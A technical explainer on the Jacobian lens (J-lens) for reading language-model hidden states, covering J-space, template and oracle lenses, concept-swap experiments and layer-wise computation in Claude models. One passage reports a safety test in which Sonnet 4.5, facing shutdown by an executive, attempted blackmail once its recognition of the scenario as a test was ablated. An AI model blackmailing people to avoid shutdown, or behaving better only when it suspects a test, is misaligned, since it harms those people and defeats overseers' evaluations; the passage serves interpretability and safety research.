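The right-hand side is the slope from an ordinary least-squares regression of f(h) on h. The J-lens would then be the best linear forecast of the model's future final states, apart from a constant.

For example, if h1 in the toy network is normally distributed around zero, the neuron is active half the time, so the average slope is 0.5. Regression also gives 0.5. If h1 is instead 2 half the time and −1 the other half, the average slope is still 0.5, but the regression line through the two points has slope 2/3. A lens with that slope would break the tie at (2, 0) in favour of B.

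Real hidden states are not normally distributed, and the layers above them are not linear. Yan and colleagues estimated both sources of error in Qwen3-8B and found that they are smaller in layers closer to the output. They suggest this explains why readouts are poor in early layers.

A further condition, that the final state depend only on h, seems harder to meet, because in a transformer that state depends on the whole text. If the text is French, h may encode that fact while the later layers get the language from other positions. A regression would still use h to predict French words, because the two are correlated. The derivative would not reflect this correlation, because changing h alone would have no effect on whether the model predicts French. So despite the equality, the J-lens is not just another trained lens, and the two differ most where a state carries information that the model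 doesn't take from it.

Yan and colleagues also measured the squared size of the Jacobian for each position pair and found that a small fraction of pairs accounts for most of the total, increasingly so in later layers. Many of the large Jacobians link a position to itself or to a near neighbour. Others involve a few positions that influence many later ones or receive influence from many earlier ones. So although the definition gives every pair equal weight, the matrix mostly reflects short-range effects and a few influential tokens. These figures do not directly measure each pair's share of J, because squaring exaggerates the concentration somewhat and a few large matrices can partly cancel when averaged.

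### A direction for every token

The unembedding has one row u_w for each vocabulary token w. Multiplying it by J_ℓ gives one row per token as well, and these rows are the J-lens vectors:

v_w = J_ℓᵀ u_w.

The lens gives each token w a direction in the residual stream at layer ℓ. Moving a state along this direction raises the score of w, on average over contexts and over current and later positions. In models with RMSNorm, the formula should also include the learned rescaling of the final state. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes the score of w as the inner product of the state h with J_ℓᵀ Γ u_w, divided by the root-mean-square size of J_ℓ h, where Γ is the diagonal matrix of learned factors. The divisor is the same for every token, so only the inner products affect the ranking.

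A researcher who cares about one concept can therefore skip the rest of the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues compute the inner product or cosine similarity between a state and one chosen vector, and count the concept as present if it exceeds a threshold. This per-token probe doesn't need the full matrix, because its vector can be computed with one backward pass per sequence, starting from the token's row of the unembedding. Researchers can also use the same vectors to change a state, for example by strengthening one concept or swapping it for another.

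A ranked list has an obvious weakness as an inventory of what a state contains. Tokens such as "spider", "spiders" and "Spider" probably have similar vectors, so a state aligned with one will score highly on all three, and they can push a second concept down the list. To get a less repetitive inventory, Gurnee and colleagues look for a short sum of J-lens vectors that reconstructs the state:

h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k, with every coefficient c at least zero.

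Gradient pursuit, a greedy algorithm, finds the vectors. It picks the vector that best matches the state, adjusts the coefficients to reduce the reconstruction error, subtracts the weighted sum from the state, and repeats the process on the remainder. Once "spider" is in the sum, the remainder has little in common with "spiders", so the next choice is more likely to be a different concept.

The ranked list, the cosine and the decomposition can give different answers for the same state. In the toy network with the neuron active 80 per cent of the time, the J-lens vectors are (0.2, 0) for A and (0.8, 1) for B. For the state (2, 0) they give:

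| | Inner product | Cosine similarity | Coefficient in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1.00 | 10 |
| B | 1.6 | 0.62 | 0 |

The readout ranks B first because a change along h1 mainly raises B's score. But the state is an exact multiple of A's vector, so the decomposition contains only A. This example, with two tokens in two dimensions, is extreme, but the cause of the conflict is general. A J-lens vector is a gradient, so it measures how a change to the state would affect a token's score. Decomposing the state into these vectors also assumes that the model writes a concept along the same direction that later layers are sensitive to.

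### J-space

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of states that exactly equal a weighted sum of at most k J-lens vectors with no negative coefficients, where k is usually no more than 25. The J-space is not a subspace. Without the limits on the number of terms and their signs, it would include every state, because the vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions and the J-lens vectors together span the whole stream.

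For a fixed choice of k vectors, the non-negative sums form a cone with its tip at the origin. The J-space is the union of these cones over all possible choices. In the toy network with k = 1, it consists of two half-lines from the origin, one through (0.2, 0) and one through (0.8, 1). Adding a nonzero point from each gives a point on neither, so the J-space is not a subspace. With k = 2, the J-space is the wedge between the half-lines. The state (−1, 0) points away from both half-lines, so its nearest point in the wedge is the origin.

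That nearest point is the state's J-space component, and the rest of the state is its non-J-space component. In practice, gradient pursuit finds only an approximation, because a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens has too many combinations to try. Gurnee and colleagues estimated how many vectors are active at a time by adding them one by one until the next improved the reconstruction less than a random direction would. According to *J-Space*, the median levels off at about 25 in the middle layers. With that many vectors, the component accounts for no more than 10 per cent of the variance of the hidden states. The remaining 90 per cent or more consists of information that a short list of vocabulary directions cannot describe.

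Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of k is somewhat arbitrary. Their formal definition is also not entirely consistent. The formula takes the full linear span of each set of k vectors, which allows negative coefficients, while the accompanying text describes non-negative sums. In the toy network with k = 1, the formula would extend both half-lines to full lines, so the J-space would include (−1, 0), which non-negative sums exclude.

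The definition lets us compare alternative versions of the J-space. For each state x, let d(x) be its distance to the nearest point of a given J-space. Two J-spaces are close if their values of d are nearly equal on the states the model produces, even if the underlying vectors differ. Adding vectors for new words gives a J-space that contains the original one, so d can only decrease or stay the same.

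### Words of more than one token

The J-lens has no vector for a word that the model's tokeniser splits into pieces. In a transcript about blackmail, the readout contained the fragments "black" and "ext", and for "photosynthesis" the closest match was "phot". A reader can often guess the word from a fragment, but an automatic search for "blackmail" would miss it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists this restriction to single tokens among the method's main limitations and notes that the logit lens and tuned lens share it.

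Differentiating the probability of a multi-token word does not easily solve this problem. That probability depends on the model first producing the word's opening tokens, so computing the gradient requires sampling them. Averaging the scores of the word's tokens did not help either.

Gurnee and colleagues instead built a "template lens" from examples. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that stop just before the word would appear, then averaged the model's hidden states at the last position. The vector for word w is

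t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ),

where μ_w is the average for that word, μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the states over all the passages, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Stein's lemma provides the link to the J-lens. If hidden states were normally distributed and determined the next word on their own, this vector would be roughly the average gradient of the word's probability.

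On two-step questions whose unstated intermediate was one to four tokens long, the J-lens found single-token intermediates well but got much worse as the words grew longer. The template lens did about equally well at every length, though slightly worse than the J-lens on single tokens. It also made new interventions possible. When the researchers swapped the Tchaikovsky template for the Beethoven one, the model said the composer of *Swan Lake* was "German" instead of "Russian", but swapping the vectors for "tch" and "beeth" did not have this effect.

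However, the template lens shares some problems with trained lenses. It sometimes skips to the answer in early layers, and a few words appear in its readouts almost regardless of the text. Each word also requires a few hundred forward passes, and someone has to list it in advance. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* includes a template lens for the open model Qwen3.6-27B, along with J-lenses for eight models and versions of those lenses with a modified backward pass.

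Gurnee and colleagues trained an "oracle lens" on Claude Haiku 4.5 to find phrases that nobody has listed. One model proposes phrases for a hidden state, and a second, trained on the templates, converts each phrase into a direction. Reinforcement learning rewards the first model when a non-negative sum of these directions reconstructs the state well. On held-out transcripts, the reconstructions explained 31 per cent of the variance after a rescaling that gives all directions equal variance. In the blackmail transcript, the phrases included "personal leverage over him" at an innocuous word in an email's sign-off. The oracle lens requires fine-tuning two additional models. Its phrases are also further removed from the derivative than the J-lens's single words, because they come from a trained generator.

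## Testing whether a readout is right

Suppose the J-lens ranks "spider" first at a middle layer. A researcher might conclude that the state contains enough information to identify a spider, that the model uses the direction the lens has picked out, or that this direction matters more than other directions that encode the same concept. Each conclusion is stronger than the one before and needs its own test:

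| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The concept is decodable | Check whether the lens recovers concepts that the answer requires |
| The model uses the direction | Change the state along the direction and see whether the answer follows |
| The lens's directions are privileged | Build a direction for the concept by another method, split it into a J-space component and a remainder, and compare their effects |

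*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports all three tests on Anthropic's Claude models, mostly on Sonnet 4.5.

### Recovering known concepts

Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts for which they knew what intermediate results the model should compute on the way to its answer. The sets cover multi-step factual questions, associations, multilingual prompts, order of operations in arithmetic, poetry and typos. Each intermediate result is a single token that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. For each prompt, the researchers applied the lens at one chosen position in every layer. They counted an intermediate result as recovered at k if it was among the lens's top k tokens in at least one layer, and pass@k is the share of intermediate results recovered.

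They scored each lens by plotting pass@k against the logarithm of k and taking the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the intermediate first scores 1. For example, suppose k runs from 1 to 100 and a lens's best ranks for two intermediates are 1 and 10. Then pass@k is 0.5 until k reaches 10 and 1 from there on. Ten is halfway along the logarithmic axis, so the score is 0.75.

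The J-lens scored highest on all six sets, followed by the logit lens and then the tuned lens. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on factual questions and associations, and substantial on the other four sets. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets the researchers applied the lenses at a full stop and a line break, where the next token does not indicate the intermediate. The J-lens outperformed both other lenses even when it averaged over as few as 10 prompts.

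This method scores each lens at its best layer. Finding "Mars" at 40 per cent depth counts the same as at 70 per cent, so the score may understate how much the J-lens helps in earlier layers. On factual questions, the logit lens does nearly as well as the J-lens if the only aim is to learn whether the concept appears at some layer.

There is less evidence from other models. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compares the two lenses on the open model Minerva-7B. Exactly one lens succeeded in four cases, and it was the J-lens each time. This is weak evidence of a difference, since four fair coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight. On GPT-2 small and medium, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that the logit lens did better at nearly every layer.

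Pass@k also has no baseline for related words. A question about a country may raise the ranks of many country names, and the right one could reach the top 100 along with the rest. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, corrects for this by measuring how often the intermediate appears in the top 100, subtracting the same figure for a control entity, and averaging the difference over layers chosen in advance. If the control is another country, a lens that raises all countries equally scores zero.

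### Agreement with the next token

Gurnee and colleagues also scored the lenses on the tuned lens's training objective, agreement with the model's next-token distribution, and the order was exactly reversed. The tuned lens predicted best at every depth, and the J-lens predicted worst through most of the network, with a higher KL divergence than the logit lens. The researchers call this "a feature rather than a defect", because the J-lens is not built to anticipate the output, and the directions that anticipate it best were not the ones that best revealed the intermediates.

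Half of this argument is convincing. The J-lens also covers later positions, so comparing it with the next token alone penalises it for showing a word that the model will write five tokens later. The comparison also penalises it for showing intermediates such as "Mars", which researchers want to see.

But poor next-token agreement is not evidence for the J-lens, since a random matrix would also predict the next token badly. The result is best treated as neutral, so the case for the J-lens rests on the recovery scores and the interventions. Next-token agreement is still useful in the last few layers, where all three lenses converge on the model's prediction. If a J-lens disagrees with the output there, its code probably has an error.

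### How the coordinate swap works

To find out whether the model uses a direction, Gurnee and colleagues rely mainly on the coordinate swap, which exchanges the amounts of two concepts in a state and keeps the rest. Let v_s be the J-lens vector for the source concept (spider) and v_t the vector for the target (ant), and let V be the matrix with these two vectors as its columns. Any state h splits into

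h = Vc + r,

where c = (c_s, c_t) holds the two coordinates and r is at right angles to both vectors. Multiplying by Vᵀ removes r and leaves Vᵀh = VᵀVc, so

c = (VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀh = V⁺h.

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. This formula works as long as the two vectors don't lie along the same line. Let σ be the operation that exchanges the two coordinates. The new state is Vσ(c) + r, and substituting r = h − Vc gives

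h_swapped = h + V(σ(c) − c).

Multiplying out the last term gives (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s). The swap therefore moves the state away from the spider vector and towards the ant vector, in proportion to how much more spider than ant the state contained. If it contained equal amounts of both, the swap does nothing.

For example, suppose that v_s = (1, 0, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (3.3, 0.4, 5). The inner products of h with v_s and v_t are 3.3 and 2.3, which suggests that the state has a large component along v_t, the vector for "ant". Most of the 2.3 comes from the overlap between the two vectors. The pseudoinverse corrects for the overlap and gives the coordinates c = (3, 0.5). Swapping these coordinates gives the state (2.3, 2.4, 5), with the third entry unchanged.

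The researchers sometimes double the change. In this example, that gives (1.3, 4.4, 5), whose coordinates are −2 for spider and 5.5 for ant. A double-strength swap can therefore push the state further towards the target than it originally was towards the source, and make the source coordinate negative.

### What the swaps changed

To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must identify the spider and recall how many legs it has. The J-lens readout includes "spider" at intermediate layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped spider for ant at every token position, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

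They then ran the swap on 50 two-step factual prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the true intermediate. The answer implied by the replacement became the model's top output in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along J-lens directions succeeded substantially more often than swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions on all three models.

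The researchers also ablated each lens's direction for the intermediate and measured how far the model's output distribution moved. On the multi-step factual prompts, ablating the J-lens direction caused roughly twice the KL divergence of ablating either of the other lenses' directions. This is weaker evidence than the swaps, which succeed only if the model produces one particular new answer. A J-lens vector is an average gradient of the output, so changes along it should disturb the output whether or not the model was using the concept.

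Some swaps changed the course of a computation in ways that are harder to attribute to a general disturbance. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night,", the model completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme had affected the word before it.

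Another prompt gave the model a series of past choices between A and B, ending in A, and a statement that the last outcome had made the model happy or sad. The model then had to either repeat A or switch to B. At the end of the prompt, the J-lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these contents reversed the model's choice in both versions.

A successful swap could depend on something the replacement carries besides the concept. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) includes a good control for this, though it uses trained probes and activation patching instead of a J-lens. The model runs the same layers repeatedly to follow chains of ten facts. The researchers replaced the part of a state that encodes the current entity with the same part from another chain. When the other chain had reached the same entity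 by a different route, the model kept its original answer in more than 99 per cent of cases. The patch therefore transferred mostly the entity itself, and little information about the route the other chain had taken.

### One swap, many questions

If the J-lens vector for France stands for France in general, the same swap should work whatever the question is. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four questions and four possible subjects, which gave 12 ordered pairs of source and target per question and 192 trials in total. For instance, they swapped France for China in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent.

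The target's answer ranked first in 76 of the 192 trials, or 40 per cent. At double strength, it ranked first in 101 trials. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports a similar 42 per cent at normal strength on a Qwen model.

Success varied greatly between categories. At normal strength, swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words. They sometimes worked with months and rarely with animals. When a swap failed, the model usually still gave the right answer for the original subject and ranked the target's answer lower.

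Most failures occurred when the source concept's vector was only weakly present before the swap. Under the formula, the swap hardly moves the state if c_s is barely larger than c_t. The cosine similarity between the unmodified state and the source's vector predicted success well, and it was highest for countries and lowest for number words. The researchers suggest that the model may handle small integers outside the J-space, or may represent them along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for those words. A failed swap therefore doesn't show that the model ignored the concept.

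Another experiment shows that a concept can appear in the readout without affecting how the model does a task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight short passages whose language was obvious but never stated, followed by different tasks. With a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readouts at similar rates across tasks. Swapping the concept "Spanish" for "French" made the model name French as the language, and changed its example of an author in that language from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still detected a French sentence inserted into the text.

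### Is the J-space component special?

The swaps show that changing a state along J-lens directions can redirect the answer, but the same might be true of any direction that encodes the concept. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built probe directions for the intermediates without using the lens. For each of 90 two-step prompts, they collected other prompts with different clues to the same intermediate and different questions about it. They then averaged the model's hidden states over these prompts and subtracted the average over all intermediates.

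They then used gradient pursuit to split each probe into a non-negative sum of 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The sum typically explained only 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance. Finally, they ran the swap along each part separately:

| Direction of the swap | Answers that followed it |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two concepts | 60% |
| J-space component of the probe | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
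| Remainder, with J-space coordinates clamped | 6% |

The last row accounts for a possible indirect effect of a swap in the remainder. Later layers might use the changed information to compute the new concept and write it into the J-space, which would then produce the new answer. To block this route, the researchers clamped the J-space coordinates of the original intermediate to their values from a run without a swap. The success rate fell from 28 to 6 per cent, which suggests that most of the remainder's effect passes through the J-space.

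The clamp also keeps the original concept at its normal strength, so the model has the original country in the J-space and a different one in the remainder. The 6 per cent figure shows that the output usually follows the J-space when the two conflict. This is a slightly weaker result than showing that the remainder has almost no effect of its own.

The researchers found a bigger gap when they asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They built a probe for each concept from the hidden state that follows the request "Tell me about {concept}". Only 6 to 7 per cent of the probe's variance was in the J-space. They then swapped one concept for another, rescaling all the changes to the same size, and measured how often the new concept entered the model's top five outputs. Swapping the J-space component succeeded in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 88 per cent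 for the J-lens vectors themselves and 5 per cent for the remainder of the probe. The remainder's effect disappeared when they clamped the J-space.

This second result follows partly from the method. The J-lens selects directions that make the model more likely to output a word, so we would expect them to control which word it outputs. The two-step questions are a fairer test because the model has to output something else, such as the capital of the country that the researchers swapped in. Even there, the split puts the directions that strongly affect the output on average into one part and the rest into the other. The test establishes that a small part of the probe produces most of its effect, but the J-lens had an advantage in finding that part because it selects for effects on the output.

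For single-token concepts, swaps made with the template lens were about as successful as those made with the J-lens. The template lens did modestly better on one set of questions and worse on another. The J-lens result therefore doesn't show that the J-lens vectors are the only good directions, or the best ones.

A measurement on the weights gives a similar result. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into the next MLP block and measured the size of the output. The block amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. But in the earlier of the middle layers, it amplified some sparse-autoencoder features even more, namely those most closely aligned with the J-space. The researchers take this as a sign that the J-lens only partly captures the directions the model uses, perhaps because each J-lens vector has to correspond to a single token.

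### Does the vector for France already contain Paris?

The main alternative explanation for the two-step results is that the vector for the intermediate step already contains the answer. If the J-lens vectors for France and Paris overlap, swapping France for China could also partly replace Paris with Beijing. The model could then answer "Beijing" without using the country.

This kind of overlap affects the scores of other words. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) added one word's J-lens vector to the hidden states of 19 open models and measured how the scores of other words changed. The changes correlated with the inner products between the vectors, with an average rank correlation of 0.70, compared with at most 0.04 when the words were shuffled. Adding the vector for "France" should therefore also raise the score of "Paris", to the extent that their vectors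 overlap.

The model's answer of "Beijing" doesn't rule out that the push towards China raised "China" itself more than "Beijing", as one might expect. The words "the capital of" already favour city names, so a small push could be enough to put "Beijing" ahead of "Paris".

Swapping an intermediate (France for China) might work only because it also partly swaps the answer (Paris for Beijing). If so, both swaps should take effect at the same depths. Gurnee and colleagues tried each swap at different ranges of layers and found that the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent of the network's depth. They conclude that the model uses the intermediate before it has computed the answer.

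The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who reviewed the paper at Anthropic's request, considers a subtler version of the objection. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model might work out in parallel that the topic is French and that the answer should be a capital city. Adding a general French direction to a capital-city direction could then give Paris without the model first identifying France. If so, the vectors for France and Paris would both partly measure the same French direction, and swapping either should work about equally well at a given layer.

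Nanda thinks the depth test makes this unlikely as a general account. But when he and two of his students reproduced the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the intermediate and swapping the answer worked about equally well on some of the prompts he looked at. The two findings are compatible, since the 17 per cent is a median over successful swaps on Sonnet 4.5. Some prompts may show no gap, and Qwen may take the parallel route more often. Without a depth test, a successful swap on a single prompt doesn't show whether the model took the parallel route.

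An arithmetic prompt is better evidence against the rival explanation than the capitals are. To complete "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the model has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. Gurnee and colleagues replaced each intermediate result in turn with 63. Replacing 42 substantially raised the probability of 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 raised the probability of 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. If the vector for 63 worked by carrying an answer with it, it should have favoured the same answer both times. The choice between A and B is also hard to explain this way, because the J-lens averages over general text, where "switch" has no particular connection with the letter B.

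*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) tests whether readouts are right in models that process images as well as text. When a model was given a picture of the Canadian flag and asked for the country's capital, changing only the components related to the country turned its answer from "Ottawa, Ontario" into "Athens, Attica". The researchers had excluded the tokens of the final answer when they selected the components. This makes it less likely that the change inserted the answer directly, but doesn't rule it out, since the vector for a country can overlap with the vector for its capital even when the capital's tokens are excluded. Across 40 such questions, changing the capital's components as well raised the success rate further.

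### Making the model say a word

Nanda raises a separate problem with experiments in which the model writes a longer text. Steering along or against a word's vector may simply make the model say or avoid that word. The text it has already written then affects what it does next, even if steering did not initially change its reasoning.

J-lens vectors are strong enough to steer a model towards a chosen word. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* used them to steer each of 19 open models towards 300 words, one at a time, at about half depth. In 18 of the models, the chosen word ranked first among 1,500 candidates for 92 to 100 per cent of the words. The exception, Qwen3-8B, reached 52 per cent at that depth and 98.7 per cent with steering at 73 per cent depth.

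The spider experiment largely avoids the problem, because the swap puts in "ant" and the model answers "6". It is more serious in a safety test where Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, discovers that the executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Gurnee and colleagues ablated the J-lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test in its written reasoning fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The researchers conclude that the model's recognition of the test had been preventing some of its misbehaviour.

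Nanda points out that the ablation may mainly have stopped the model from writing those words. The model would then be more likely to continue as though the threat were real, because it had never written that the scenario was a test. He suspects that deleting the same words from the output vocabulary would also have reduced how often the model called the scenario a test. That would be a useful control because it does not edit the hidden states in the middle layers.

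He still expects some real effect, because the original model never attempted blackmail, even in the roughly 52 of 180 runs where it didn't mention a test. If the true rate in those runs had been 7 per cent, as it was after the ablation, the chance of seeing no attempts would be about 2 per cent. This calculation treats the runs as independent, although they came from only six prompts, and the runs without a mention of testing may have differed in other ways.

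Experimenters can also separate the effects of adding and removing a concept. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* compares versions of its concept swap that only delete the old concept, only add the new one, or do both. A fourth version adds a random direction at the same strength, to show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the state at all. The researchers take that strength from a normal run on the new concept's own prompt, so they cannot tune it until the answer changes.

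*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* used controls of this kind when erasing the direction of a false answer in Minerva-7B. Erasing that direction produced 11 corrections, while erasing a random direction, the direction of an unrelated word or the direction of the true answer produced none. Erasing the true answer's direction disturbed the output as much as erasing the false answer's, so the size of the disturbance cannot explain the difference. Erasing the false answer's direction also made the response worse in 3 of the 25 cases.

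## What the readouts show about the order of computation

Swapping concepts in a J-lens readout can change the model's answer, so the layer at which a concept appears is evidence of when the model computes it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers follow readouts through the layers of Claude models and along the text, and their clearest sequence comes from a sum.

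### A sum in three steps

Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the arithmetic prompt from the swap experiments, "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which leads through 21 and 42 to 49. They recorded the rank of each number in the readout at the last token of the prompt. They then checked the order by changing each number at one layer at a time:

| Number | Depth at which it reaches rank 1 | Depth at which changing it changes the answer |
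|---|---|---|
| 21 | About 71% | About 71% |
| 42 | About 79% | About 79% |
| 49 | Last few layers | Last few layers |

All three numbers rank low in the first third of the network, then climb together, and separate only at around 71 per cent depth. The lens therefore doesn't show 42 starting to form only after 21 is complete. The joint climb may just mean that the model is predicting some number.

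The second check patches the residual stream instead of using the lens. To change 21 to 30, for example, one averages the hidden states over many prompts in which the first sum is 30, subtracts the average over prompts in which it is 21, and adds the difference to the residual stream at a single layer. If the later layers use the new value, the model should answer 30 × 2 + 7 = 67. The researchers tried many replacement values at every layer they sampled, and measured the logit of the implied answer minus the logit of 49. The patch changes the answer where this logit difference is above zero.

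Changing 21 worked at around 71 per cent depth and had no effect earlier or later. The late failures are the most informative, because once the model has doubled 21, changing it should no longer matter, even if the number is still present in the state. The patch therefore shows when the model uses the number, which can't be learned from the readout because it shows only that the number is present.

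In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), Neel Nanda finds this sequence particularly convincing because two different methods identify the same layers. He is less sure that the steps are as sharply divided as the chart suggests. The researchers took readings at 25 evenly spaced layers, so neighbouring readings are about four percentage points apart and may have several layers between them. The gap between 21 and 42 is only two readings.

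The lens does not show every step of the calculation. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers drew a graph linking each decoded concept to the earlier ones that contributed to it. In this graph, 42 received input from 21 and "doubled", which suggests that the model combines "times" and "2" into a single operation before applying it to 21. Swapping "doubled" for "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

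The first addition, however, does not show up in the readouts. In the graph, 21 receives some input from "seventeen" but none from 4, and swapping either of those numbers had essentially no effect on the answer. The model seems to add 4 and 17 in a form that the J-lens cannot decode.

### Three ranges of depth

Sonnet 4.5 also does arithmetic in steps when it works silently during another task. The researchers asked it to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through "crookedly", the readouts moved from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine" and then "seven". In the last few layers they switched to "edly", the rest of the word the model was copying.

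Gurnee and colleagues find a similar division on ordinary text. Up to about 38 per cent depth, the readouts are mostly noise. From there to about 92 per cent, they contain abstract concepts that persist from one position to the next, and after that they mainly predict the next token. The researchers call these ranges sensory, workspace and motor. They base the boundaries on several measures:

| Measure | Before 38% | 38–92% | After 92% |
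|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of J-lens vectors between layers | High within the range | High within the range | High within the range |
| Accuracy in predicting the next token | Mostly near zero | Slowly rising | Steeply rising |
| Excess kurtosis of the scores | Near zero | High | Falling |
| Persistence of the top token across positions | Near chance | High | Falling towards chance |
| Dimensions that the J-lens vectors span | Few | Most | More still |

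The first measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For each layer, it takes a table K with the similarity between every pair of J-lens vectors, so "spider" and "ant" might have a high entry. After centring the tables for two layers, K and L, it computes the cosine between them:

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖).

CKA is 1 if the two layers' tables, which record how the tokens relate to one another, match up to scale. Rotating all the vectors in a layer leaves its table unchanged, so two layers can score 1 even if they use different directions for the same tokens. In Claude, CKA is high between layers in the same range and lower between layers in different ranges.

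Excess kurtosis measures whether a few tokens stand out from the rest. For scores x with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

mean of ((x − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3.

Scores that follow a bell curve have an excess kurtosis of zero. If one token in a vocabulary of 1,000 scores 1 and the others score 0, the excess kurtosis is about 995. The near-zero values in the early layers therefore mean that the lens hardly singles out any token.

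To measure persistence, the researchers compared how often two nearby positions have the same top token before and after shuffling the positions. A readout that tracks the current word changes at almost every position, while one that tracks the topic can stay the same for a whole sentence.

The last row of the table describes the lens vectors. In early layers they lie close to a small subspace, so the vectors for different words differ mainly in a few directions. They spread out at around 38 per cent depth, and again near the end, where the averaged Jacobian approaches the identity.

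These measures support a division into ranges better than exact boundaries. In some models the transitions are more gradual, and sampling only 25 layers makes them look sharper than they are. The researchers acknowledge that they placed the boundary at 92 per cent after looking at the statistics, without a principled definition of what separates a workspace representation from a motor one. Every measure also depends on the J-lens, so the first boundary could result from the lens failing in early layers. Whether those layers are empty is still disputed.

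The early and late parts of the middle range also function differently. In one experiment with 63 prompts, a sentence hinted at a country without naming it, for example by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. The model then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the J-lens vector for "France" at 75 to 92 per cent depth made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Removing it at 38 to 54 per cent left the model able to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different country. Removing another country's vector had a much smaller effect. In this experiment, the early part of the range therefore helped the model avoid a word, while the late part helped it say one.

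### Mixing two countries

To test the boundary at 38 per cent without relying on the lens, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a word that was partly one country and partly another. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the country's embedding with the mixture

(1 − α)e_B + αe_A,

where e_A and e_B are the embeddings of the two country names. They used 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences and increased α from 0 to 1.

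At each layer, they then measured how far the hidden state had moved from its value for pure B towards its value for pure A. With h_α for the state produced by the mixture, this share is

s = (h_α − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖².

By definition, s is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. In the early layers, s rose smoothly with α, so a mixture containing 30 per cent of A gave an s of roughly 0.3. From about 38 per cent depth, s stayed close to 0 until α reached a threshold, then jumped close to 1.

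An average of 0.5 at the threshold could mean that every state is halfway between the two countries, or that half are near one country and half near the other. In individual trials, most values of s were near 0.5 in early layers but clustered near 0 and 1 in later layers. So by the later layers the model had settled on one country in each sentence, though not always the same one.

The researchers repeated the measurement separately for the part of the state along the two countries' J-lens vectors and for the part outside the J-space. The values for both parts became more sharply divided with depth, but this happened somewhat earlier for the first part. About halfway through the network, the first part clearly indicated one country in most trials, while the part outside the J-space still had many values near 0.5.

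This is good evidence that something changes in the model at roughly the depth where the readouts become meaningful. Most of the change took place gradually between about 21 and 42 per cent, so the evidence doesn't establish a sharp boundary at 38 per cent. It also doesn't show that the model has a special store for concepts. Blended embeddings do not occur in normal text, and a network that simply converts an unfamiliar input to the nearest familiar one could behave the same way.

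Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, propose a slightly different test. They would present one stimulus at increasing strength, such as an image with rising contrast, and check whether the J-space switches on at a threshold. This would test whether a weak input registers at all, whereas the country experiment tests how the model chooses between two inputs. They still accept that the country results show a rapid change to an all-or-none representation.

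### Order along the text

A model often computes a concept several positions before using it. Nanda gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model already retrieves facts such as basketball and Chicago, although only later words determine which of them is relevant. A later position then collects that fact. In the couplet about the soldier, the readout likewise showed the planned rhyme "fight" at the start of the line it would end.

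The timing of a computation can differ between models that give similar answers. In one prompt, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and adds that "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", the J-lens readout for the finished Claude model included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". When the dose was a standard 1,000 mg, it included "safe" and "safely" instead. In the base model, which has not yet been trained as an assistant, the readout was about pain and feelings for both doses. Gurnee and colleagues found the same difference on small sets of prompts about other hazards and about bereavement. The base model gave similar replies, but it tended to represent these reactions only once it began to reply.

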